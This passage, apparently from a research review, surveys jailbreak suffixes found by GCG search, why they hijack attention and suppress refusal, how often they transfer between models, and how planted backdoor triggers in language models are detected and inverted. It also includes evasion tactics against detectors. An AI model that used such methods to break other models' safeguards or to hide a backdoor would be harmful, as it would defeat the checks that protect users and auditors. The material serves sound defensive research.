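The scores of all the parts of a prompt add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 0), the instruction (−1, 2) and everything else (1, −1). The total is (3, 1), and **Y** · **Y** is 10. The suffix then scores 9/10 = 0.9, the instruction (−3 + 2)/10 = −0.1 and the rest (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. The instruction scores close to 0, even though its contribution isn't small, because that contribution is nearly perpendicular to the total. A part can score above 1 if the scores of the other parts add up to a negative number.

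On 30 harmful instructions, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, requests for a particular style, orders to begin the response with something harmless, and handwritten jailbreaks. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind, and the instruction's own dominance dropped sharply. The researchers call this hijacking.

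They then compared average dominance with universality for 350 suffixes. The link was strongest in the later-middle layers. At layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), while dominance in the first and last layers had no correlation with universality. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation at any layer was 0.62. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, although the most universal suffixes all had very high dominance.

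This part of the evidence is correlational. The link between dominance and universality remained when the researchers measured dominance only on attempts that the model had refused, which suggests that dominance isn't just a by-product of success. A more serious concern is that many of the suffixes came from different stages of the same searches, and dominance rises as a search proceeds. If universality also rises, the two could move together without one causing the other. Suffixes from the same search also aren't fully independent, so the true confidence interval is probably wider than the published one.

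Experiments that change the attention provide better evidence. When the researchers made a search favor attention to the suffix, it found suffixes that were more universal on average in all three models. They also built a defense that reduces attention. In each prompt, it finds the strongest 1% of attention weights from the user's text to the template tokens and cuts them to a tenth of their value. The defense can be applied without knowing whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it starts.

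| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a second test, which measures helpfulness, the largest loss was 2.2 points. The starting rate is 60% in every row because the researchers chose a mix of prompts in which 60% had already succeeded, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. The suffixes also came from searches on undefended models. A search with the defense on might still find suffixes that spread their influence over more tokens.

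### Larger models and other attacks

The knockout and patching results come from a model with about two billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Somewhat larger models show a similar shift of attention. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters and measured how much attention each gave to a harmful request during an attack, as a fraction of what it gave to the request alone. In Gemma-2-9B, the median fraction was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search and 0.3 at the end. Since attention weights add up to 1, adding any text takes some away from the request, which may explain the 0.8. Added text can't explain the further drop, because the suffix stayed the same length during the search.

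Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two attacks that don't use gibberish suffixes. One rewrites the prompt around the request, and the other puts many example conversations before it. *Attention Tracker* (2024) describes a similar shift of attention in prompt injection, from the original instruction to the injected one. Most of this evidence is also correlational. Hu and colleagues did find that concentrating attention on fewer tokens reduces attack success. But they point out that the model might concentrate on the request and refuse it, or concentrate on the attack text and lose track of the request. Only the first would confirm their explanation.

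Attention weights can also mislead. In a model with seven billion parameters, *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) found that tokens accounting for only 6 to 8% of the attention to a key word carried most of its causal effect. *IterInject* (2026) found that blocking attention to an injected passage in the most relevant layers of a 27-billion-parameter model reversed only 32% of successful attacks. This result is only loosely comparable to the near-total effect in Gemma-2-2B, because the attack was different and the block covered only some layers. Still, large models may not have a single path that is as critical.

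### Planted triggers and ordinary language heads

A search can only use pathways that the finished model already has, but training might build a separate mechanism for a planted trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless triggers during training, each a three-word Latin phrase. One makes the model continue English text in French, and the other in German.

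To find the heads involved, the researchers ran each model on English text with a fake Latin phrase the same length as the real trigger. They replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without any trigger, copying the head's output from runs on French or German text. This gave two lists of the ten most influential heads for each language, one for the trigger and one for ordinary text.

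The lists overlapped substantially, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) between 0.18 and 0.43. Chance would give an index below 0.01. For lists of ten, this range means three to six shared heads. The most important shared head also produced similar output in both situations, except for French in the smallest model. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so these heads didn't arise simply from planting the triggers.

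Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but hardly affected the two larger models in French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that heavy training on French gave these models spare pathways. If so, other components took over for the removed heads. The evidence that triggered and ordinary text both need the shared heads is therefore good for German but weak for French in the larger models.

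*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. Attention heads in the early layers combined the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position. In much of the middle and later layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English internal states labeled the triggered text English. But overwriting the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still there. The final layer turned it into French words, using the same component that handles ordinary French.

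Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. This description is less certain, since they also found that the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The classifiers do show that an auditor who checked the middle layers for signs of French would have missed this trigger.

A feature that identifies triggered prompts doesn't necessarily cause the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many simpler features. Some features in the 8B model identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch. Removing a selected set of other features at one layer cut French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to prompts with no trigger produced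 French 89% of the time. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features found the same way almost never produced German.

### Overriding the context or borrowing a pathway

The dominance results suggest that a universal suffix overrides its context. If almost nothing from the instruction reaches the template tokens, it shouldn't matter much which instruction it was. The instruction must still affect the computation, though, because a successful jailbreak answers the particular request. Dominance probably covers only what reaches the template tokens, and as the model writes its reply, each new token can attend to the instruction directly. On this reading, the suffix overrides the early choice between refusing and complying, while the instruction still determines what the reply is about.

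In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the internal states of each of 13 chat models that controls refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, they added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests. The signal along this direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix in one small model, but it suggests that the suffix makes the model handle harmful requests as it normally handles harmless ones.

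The idea that adversarial inputs rely on something the model already uses predates current chatbots. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these inputs exploit patterns that are predictive in the training data but are brittle and make no sense to people.

Both descriptions seem partly right for GCG suffixes, which use an ordinary pathway but act on it with unusual strength. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the suffixes' dominance unusual even compared with that of the most dominant text added to harmless requests. This is presumably why their defense could weaken the strongest connections with so few side effects. The French trigger also combines the two, with its own hidden signal through the middle layers and a normal exit. All three Gaperon studies concern switching languages, so whether backdoors for harmful behavior work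 the same way is an open question.

If planted triggers do reuse the model's existing pathways, they will be harder to remove, because disrupting those pathways can damage normal output. For searched suffixes, such reuse suggests a limit on universality. With all 741 of Ben-Tov and colleagues' instructions, the model has to choose whether to refuse, and that choice comes at the same point in the prompt. A suffix that strongly affects the model at that point can work on many of these instructions, but there is no reason to expect it to have any particular effect in contexts where refusal was never likely.

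## Whether triggers carry over to other models

A suffix found by searching on one model might also work on another if such suffixes exploit pathways that a model already has, and if separately trained models develop similar pathways. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes often transfer, even to commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. Later tests found transfer much less reliable, although part of the disagreement comes from differences in which models the researchers tested and how they counted successes.

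### The claim from 2023

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, using 25 harmful requests. They then added the resulting suffixes to 388 other harmful requests and sent these to commercial models.

| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
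| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is the share of requests for which at least one suffix worked. It shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it doesn't measure how reliably any one fragment works. The best single suffix on GPT-4 had a lift of 26.5 percentage points.

The result meant that keeping a model's weights secret might not protect it. An attacker could run the whole search on an open model, and the target model's company would see nothing until the attacker submitted the finished suffix. Each new open model would also give attackers another option for the search. Auditors with only black-box access to a product could perhaps search on an open model too.

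Some of these rates could be misleading. For PaLM-2, the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. If each reply had only a 5% chance of complying, the measured success rate would still be 34%, close to the rate for the best single suffix. The open model Pythia-12B complied nearly 100% of the time with a suffix, but it did so just as often when the researchers only asked it to begin with "Sure, here's".

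Vicuna was also an unusual source model because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues suggested that this could explain the high rates on OpenAI's models, since attacks on image classifiers transfer much better when one model has learned from another. A low rate on a commercial product may be due to filtering outside the model rather than the model's own resistance to the suffix. Claude's chat interface, for example, appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model.

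### A test on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open models. They ran GCG on three of the ensembles (groups of source models) that Zou and colleagues had used, and produced three triggers for each ensemble. Each search used 25 instructions, and the researchers measured lift on the same 25, which should have favored the triggers.

The mean lift was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. These models gave no harmful replies to the benchmark's instructions without a trigger, so a mean of zero implies that none of the nine triggers drew a harmful reply from any of them. The triggers transferred somewhat to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat.

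Gemma, Llama2 and Starling were trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models such as Vicuna and Koala learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Triggers transferred more often to the models that learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, though not always.

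To study this contrast, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned models from the pretrained model behind Llama2-7B-Chat. They trained one to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat's replies. Without a trigger, it gave harmful replies to an average of only 0.2% of the instructions in five benchmarks, so a developer checking for refusals would have considered it about as safe as Llama2-7B-Chat. But GCG found effective triggers for it within the first few steps, while searches on Llama2-7B-Chat were slower and often failed. The comparison doesn't control for the amount or variety of safety data, so it doesn't prove that preference optimization itself made the difference.

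Triggers also failed to transfer within a family, from Llama2-7B-Chat to Llama2-13B-Chat and in the other direction. Many of these triggers barely worked on their own source model, so their failures are weak evidence about whether an effective trigger would transfer. Those from the 13B model had an average lift of 4 percentage points on that model. Two of the three had no effect, so the third worked on 3 of the 25 instructions. The failures from 7B to 13B are somewhat better evidence, since some searches on the 7B model succeeded.

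Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG runs on preference-trained models don't yield a good trigger, and that triggers from any one ensemble don't transfer to most other models. They don't claim that no trigger transfers to preference-trained models. This caution is appropriate with so few triggers. Even if 28% of them transferred to a given model, nine in a row would fail about one time in twenty.

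### How the counting affects the verdict

Meade and colleagues reproduced much of the earlier work when they followed its methods more closely, including the string-matching judge. On held-out instructions, their best trigger for Vicuna-7B succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 98% in the original study. Their best trigger for Llama2-7B-Chat succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 84%. They also confirmed the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

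The number of runs matters because GCG's results vary widely between runs. The three triggers for Llama2-7B-Chat averaged 38.0% on held-out instructions, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Reporting the best of the three instead of the average adds almost 22 points. A team that ran the search once could have concluded that the model was fairly resistant or very vulnerable, depending on the trigger it found.

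The string-matching judge counts a reply as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. It can err in both directions. When asked for advice on stealing from a store, one Starling model agreed cheerfully but then gave tips for avoiding theft, which the judge could easily count as a successful attack. The list also includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer that uses it would count as a refusal.

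Meade and colleagues also drew their instructions from a more diverse subset of 50. In the original benchmark, 25 instructions contain the word "bomb", and a suffix that works on one of these will probably work on many of the others, which makes it look more universal than it is.

Researchers also have to choose how many replies to sample. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and scored them from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so judging those prompts by a single reply would often have been misleading. Counting only the best of ten replies overstates how reliably a prompt works, since a prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being counted as a success.

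### Similar representations as an explanation

Angell and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks transfer when two models represent text in similar ways. To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of the last token, 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. They then compared the two models' lists:

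Similarity = (neighbor pairs on both models' lists) / (neighbor pairs on either model's list)

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt, their combined list for each prompt has 150 entries, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Models whose neighbors overlapped only by chance would score about 0.005.

The researchers compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. These form 190 pairs, or 380 if each direction counts separately. The jailbreaks came from applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Most of the strategies were things like role-play, encodings and handwritten instructions, and few were suffixes found by search. The results are therefore about jailbreaks in general and may not hold equally well for short fragments.

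For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak's average score on the source model predicted its success on the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the target had scored higher on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. AUROC was never low for highly similar pairs, but it varied widely for less similar ones. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

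AUROC measures how predictable transfer is, not how often it happens. If only the 1% of jailbreaks that scored highest on the source worked on the target, the AUROC would be 1. The researchers chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship might be a little weaker on new models.

These findings are correlational, but the researchers also manipulated similarity directly by training models to imitate the harmless replies of a model from another family, using three pairs of models. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to an increase from about 44 shared neighbors in 100 to about 59. Transfer to the imitated model increased in all three pairs.

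This is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, but imitation also changes a model's style and perhaps its weaknesses, and transfer didn't closely track similarity during training. The imitated model never changed, so each jailbreak in the fixed set worked as well on it as before. The increase in these jailbreaks' transfer rate means only that success on the imitating model had become a better predictor of success on the imitated one. Suffixes from new searches also transferred more often, which is harder to explain this way.

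Meade and colleagues' results include an apparent counterexample. Their imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat started from the same pretrained model and was trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's replies. They tested triggers found on the imitation and many other models against Llama2-7B-Chat, but even those from the best source model barely transferred. Nobody measured how similar the imitation and Llama2-7B-Chat were. Still, the result suggests that a resistant model can be safe from triggers found on a closely related model, and that training one model on another's replies isn't always enough to make its triggers work on the other.

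Similarity also can't explain why transfer is sometimes stronger in one direction, because it is the same in both. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than the reverse. They searched for 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and related success to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified. For each prompt and suffix, they computed:

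Suffix push = (refusal signal of the prompt alone) − (refusal signal of the prompt with the suffix)

The refusal signal is the dot product of the model's internal state with the refusal direction. A suffix's push is the amount by which it lowers this signal, so a suffix that lowers it from 6 to 1 has a push of 5. Suffixes that transferred tended to have a large push, and requests that started with a weaker signal were easier to attack. This could explain the asymmetry, since a suffix strong enough for a model that refuses firmly may have more push than it needs on one that refuses less firmly. The two accounts are compatible, because a push found on one model presumably carries over only if the other model represents refusal in a related way.

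More recent evidence supports the similarity account only within model families. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) compared GCG transfer with four measures of model similarity. Within families, more similar pairs had more transfer, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.91. Between families, all four correlations were negative, from −0.30 to −0.69. An attacker who searches on an open model to attack a commercial one usually crosses families, so similarity may predict transfer poorly in the case that worries defenders most.

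Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless built a defense on the idea. They trained models to make their representations of harmful requests less similar to another model's, then tested them with suffixes from 19 other models. Across five defended models, transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. Before the defense, the rate for Mistral-7B was 36%.

But the training also moved these representations toward refusal, so the improvement can't be attributed to lower similarity alone. Attacks optimized directly on the defended models also became less successful in 21 of 25 tests, which suggests that the models were harder to attack in general. Reducing similarity alone stopped most attacks, but at full strength it also garbled the models' ordinary replies. That result is hard to interpret because a model that can't write coherently can't give a harmful answer.

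Some triggers may transfer because several models understand them as instructions, not because the models share a flaw. Zou and colleagues noticed that parts of some suffixes read like rough instructions for how to begin the reply, which any model that follows instructions might obey. Akar reports that suffixes for answering in German transferred well between small models, while the results for refusal were weaker. If the German suffixes work as plain requests, they could transfer for the same reason.

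### Tests on newer models

The commercial models in the 2023 study are long obsolete, but Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested more recent ones in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied prompt injection in agents that read emails, calendars and other documents. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to search for fragments that would make the agent carry out an injected instruction when placed around it. They then took the fragments that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models.

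Fragments optimized over many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself. Within the Qwen family, the rate was 36.0% on a 32-billion-parameter model, 29.6% on a 235-billion-parameter model and 22.3% on a reasoning version of the largest model. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures are reliabilities rather than lifts, so some of the successes within the Qwen family may come from the instruction alone. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no fragment around it succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four task areas, 20% in another and almost never in the other two, for an average of about 11%.

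The study's measure of success is unusually reliable, because software can check whether the agent actually sent the email or moved the money. Hofer and colleagues compared these checks with the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, which they had used to guide a different kind of search. GPT-5-mini identified every real success but also counted many failed attacks as successes. Only 52.3% of the attacks that it scored as successful on Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29.4% of those on GPT-5. Relying on it would have overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.9 on Qwen3-4B and 3.4 on GPT-5, so a judge like this can make a resistant model look much more vulnerable than it is.

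Transfer can also fail between two versions of the same model when a defender sets out to prevent it. *Snare* (2026) describes a defense that adds a small set of trained weights to a model. Suffixes found on the original model never worked on the defended version, and those found on the defended version almost never worked on the original. Since the added weights were designed for this purpose, the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect.

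On this evidence, transfer within a model family is a real risk, but triggers found on a small open model rarely transfer to another company's leading models. Newer models have already replaced the commercial ones that Hofer and colleagues tested, and a search on a larger open model might give different results. Low rates can matter at scale, since an attacker with a 1% success rate who reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 100 times.

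A small open model is a poor substitute for the product an auditor wants to examine. A fragment that works on a related model is worth trying on the product, but its failure there is only weak evidence that the product has no triggers. Developers who fine-tune a model on a safer model's replies also need to search the new model separately, because it can learn to refuse in the same way without becoming as hard to attack, as happened with Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat.

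## Recovering the trigger of a backdoor

A search like GCG accepts any fragment that produces the behavior, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor wants the specific trigger that the attacker planted. Trigger inversion is the task of recovering that trigger, often from the finished model alone. The auditor can then filter the trigger out of incoming text or retrain the model to ignore it.

### Inversion in classifiers

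The idea comes from image classifiers, which have a short, fixed list of possible outputs. The auditor supposes that each class in turn is the backdoor's target. For class *t*, a search looks for the smallest change *d* that moves inputs from all the other classes into *t*:

minimize over *d*: [average over clean inputs *x* of Loss(*t*; *x* with *d*)] + λ × size(*d*)

The loss is lower for changes that work on every input, the size term is lower for small changes, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a classifier recognizes ten kinds of road sign. To make it label every image as a stop sign, the search would normally have to add much of a stop sign. But if a backdoor already makes the classifier label any image with a small yellow square as a stop sign, adding the square is enough. If nine classes need patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, an auditor has reason to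 suspect that the tenth is the backdoor's target, and the 9-pixel patch is an estimate of the trigger.

This works only if the trigger is small and has the same effect on nearly every input. Class-conditional triggers, which affect images of only one class, would require a separate search for every pair of classes (90 searches in this example instead of 10). The method also depends on comparing each class with the others. A class with very distinctive features can look like a target even in a clean model, and two classes are too few to compare, so the auditor has to set a threshold some other way.

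In TrojAI, a US intelligence program, research teams competed to detect backdoors in models. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare against, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Detectors built for one type of model also worked poorly on others. Those that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

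In the program's assessment of large language models, Reese and colleagues write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

### Why text is harder

Recovering a trigger is hard partly because tokens, unlike pixels, are discrete, though methods such as GCG overcome this to some extent. A larger problem is that a chatbot has no list of classes for an auditor to try. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose output is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible outputs, and the auditor would have to search for a trigger for each.

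The researchers also tried to recover the trigger and the output together. They trained Llama-2-7B to produce a fixed sentence whenever a certain five-word trigger appeared, then searched with GCG, PEZ, Wallace and colleagues' method, and a method designed for text backdoors. Each search adjusted the trigger until the model gave similar next-token probabilities after every prompt. It then fixed the most likely token as the start of the output and moved on to the next token.

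After 1,000 steps, all four searches had a loss of about 4.5. The real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1, so the searches missed a far better solution. Shen and colleagues suggest that the problem gets harder with each output token, because a new trigger must still produce all the earlier tokens.

Text classifiers avoid this problem because they have a fixed list of classes, but some words naturally favor a class, such as "magnificent" in a film review. A search that rewards any word that pushes reviews toward "positive" will therefore return words of praise, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

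### Growing a trigger token by token

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, designed a search that discounts such words. For a candidate trigger *z* and a suspected target class *t*, it minimizes:

*L*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + λ*K*(*z*)

To compute *M*, the search adds the candidate *z* to clean examples from the other classes, then subtracts the average probability of *t* from the average probability of the correct class. *M* is 1 if the model always gives the correct class a probability of 1, and −1 if it always gives *t* a probability of 1. *K* measures how much *z* resembles the target class, using the average cosine similarity between the model's internal state for *z* and its states for clean examples of *t*. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A compliment has a low *M* but a high *K*, so its total score is poor.

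The search scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of these, in different orders, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats the step for sequences of three tokens. Before the search, Li and colleagues removed about 6,100 tokens that the model already associated strongly with one of the classes before fine-tuning. The penalty *K* has to account for the remaining associations.

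Li and colleagues tested the search on ten copies of Google's FLAN-T5-small, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Five copies were clean. The other five had a backdoor that made the model call a review positive if it came with a neutral three-word phrase. One word of the phrase ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. In one model, the correct pair of words ranked eighth, so a search that kept only five candidates would have lost it. A search that kept 20 ranked the full trigger second. Li and colleagues list three-word results for only one other model, in which the full trigger ranked first.

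The poisoned models also differed clearly from the clean ones in the share of reviews that the best candidates flipped and in the model's confidence in the wrong answers. But the researchers hadn't fixed a threshold in advance, and the test was mainly a demonstration because it used only one small model, two classes and one trigger.

A larger study by the same group, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, shows how badly the search does without a penalty. In one poisoned FLAN-T5-small, ranking about 30,000 tokens by *M* alone put a word from the trigger in 830th place. The top ten were words like "Effective" and "proficient". The new method replaces *K* with a penalty on the direction in which a candidate moves the model's internal state:

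*C*(*z*) = average cosine similarity between [state(*x* with *z*) − state(*x*)] and [state(*x*′) − state(*x*)]

Here *x* is a clean example from another class and *x*′ is one from the target class. The first bracket is the shift that the candidate causes, and the second is the shift that leads directly from *x* to the target class. Adding a compliment to a negative review shifts it in that direct direction, much as real praise would. A planted trigger produces the same answer through a different shift. In the model that Li and colleagues examined, the full trigger's shift pointed slightly away from the target class.

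Adding the penalty moved the trigger word from 830th to 2nd in the ranking and "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th. "Effective" had an *M* of 0.241 and a *C* of 0.327, while the trigger word had 0.798 and 0.100. With λ set to 50, their totals are 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty makes up most of both totals, so the results could depend heavily on λ and on the layer that supplies the internal states.

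To choose the detection settings, the auditor makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in half of them, and sees which settings detect it best without flagging the other copies. This doesn't require a collection of known clean models, which an auditor rarely has.

Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on four models with up to 4 billion parameters and on two datasets, one with two classes and one with seven. Across all the settings, the search flagged 448 of 480 poisoned models (93%) and named the right target class, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean ones. For seven combinations of model and dataset, these are the average shares of the trigger's tokens that each search recovered:

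| Search | One-token trigger | Three-token trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 98% | 91% |
| The same search without the penalty | 63% | 13% |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 35% | 16% |
| GBDA | 1% | 2% |

The penalty evidently matters most for the longer trigger. But the comparison includes only two triggers, a meaningless two-letter token and the neutral phrase from the 2025 study, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of trigger rather than its length. A token also counts as recovered even if it is in the wrong position. The results for the search without the penalty are identical in three of the seven combinations, which may be a copying error.

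Growing the trigger one token at a time makes the search feasible. For a three-token trigger, it takes about as much compute as 101 scans of the vocabulary for each class. Testing every three-token string from the 58,000 English tokens that the researchers allowed for the Qwen models would take as much compute as 3.4 billion scans. The search still took about 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, on one GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes. A version that searches over free vectors instead of tokens took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it can't recover the trigger's tokens.

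An attacker could try to evade the penalty with a trigger made of words typical of the target class. CSO-LLM still detected the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger was one positive adjective, but in none when it was two. However, the two-word backdoor was much easier to notice. Other positive words set it off with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the neutral phrase, and an existing filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger from incoming text.

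### Reconstructing the output

CSO-LLM applies only to models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers. BAIT can examine models that write free text, because it searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger.

A language model learns a backdoor the same way it learns other text, by predicting each token from everything before it. If a trigger always leads to the same sentence, the model learns to start that sentence when the trigger appears and to predict each part of the sentence from the part before. If the sentence appears nowhere else in the training data, its first token is often enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

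Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. It applies to an ordinary prompt followed by the first *t* − 1 tokens of the attacker's output. With a large vocabulary and a typical amount of poisoned data, one term is negligible, which leaves approximately:

P(next token of the attacker's output) ≥ α^((*t* + 1)/*m*)

Here *m* is the length of the output, and α is the probability that the model produces all of it when the trigger is present. With α = 0.8 and *m* = 10, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The derivation assumes that the trigger and output appear only in the poisoned examples. Since that isn't always true, the measured probabilities sometimes fell below the bound.

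To scan a model, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the output. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token and usually takes the most probable one. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of the tokens chosen this way. In a clean model, different prompts lead to different continuations, so the average probabilities stay low. BAIT flags the model if any sequence has a Q-score above 0.9.

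Taking the most probable token can give the wrong result because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. Shen and colleagues describe a backdoor whose output begins "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to an ordinary sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37, and the scan missed the backdoor. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT therefore looks one token ahead. The most probable next token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". When the probabilities are spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons the sequence to save time.

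On 122 open models, about half of them with backdoors, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five methods that search for the trigger and output together averaged 0.61. With a threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. Most of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, which would make a search for the trigger much harder but doesn't affect BAIT.

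BAIT needs the probabilities of the next token but not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models. The service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but BAIT still flagged all three models and recovered the backdoor's exact output in two.

BAIT also ranked first in a TrojAI round on language models, with a perfect AUROC on 12 models. Several of its developers belonged to one of the program's research teams. The sample is small, but together with the other results, this one suggests that Reese and colleagues' conclusion about language models is too broad for backdoors with a fixed output.

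An auditor who uses BAIT learns what a tampered model would write but not what input would trigger it. The method also works less well when the output varies. When Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the output, the Q-score fell below the threshold in two of four models, though in those two the backdoor worked only about half the time. In another test, an attacker altered 40% of the training data to weaken the links between the output's tokens, which lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just under the threshold. But this also reduced the model's score on ordinary requests by a third, and the backdoor activated without its trigger in 9% of prompts. A backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program is harder for BAIT, because there is no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

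### Leaking the poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that recovers triggers from models that write free text, including models with backdoors that make them write insecure code. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize and reproduce parts of their training data. A poisoned model may have memorized the examples that created its backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger.

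The scanner first gives the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message. The model often then writes a user message itself, which can closely resemble a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine keep several partial texts and compare them, and the other 500 choose at random with varying restrictions. For the planted backdoors that produce a fixed output, the average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model. For the backdoors that produce insecure code, it was 42% in one model and 51% in the other.

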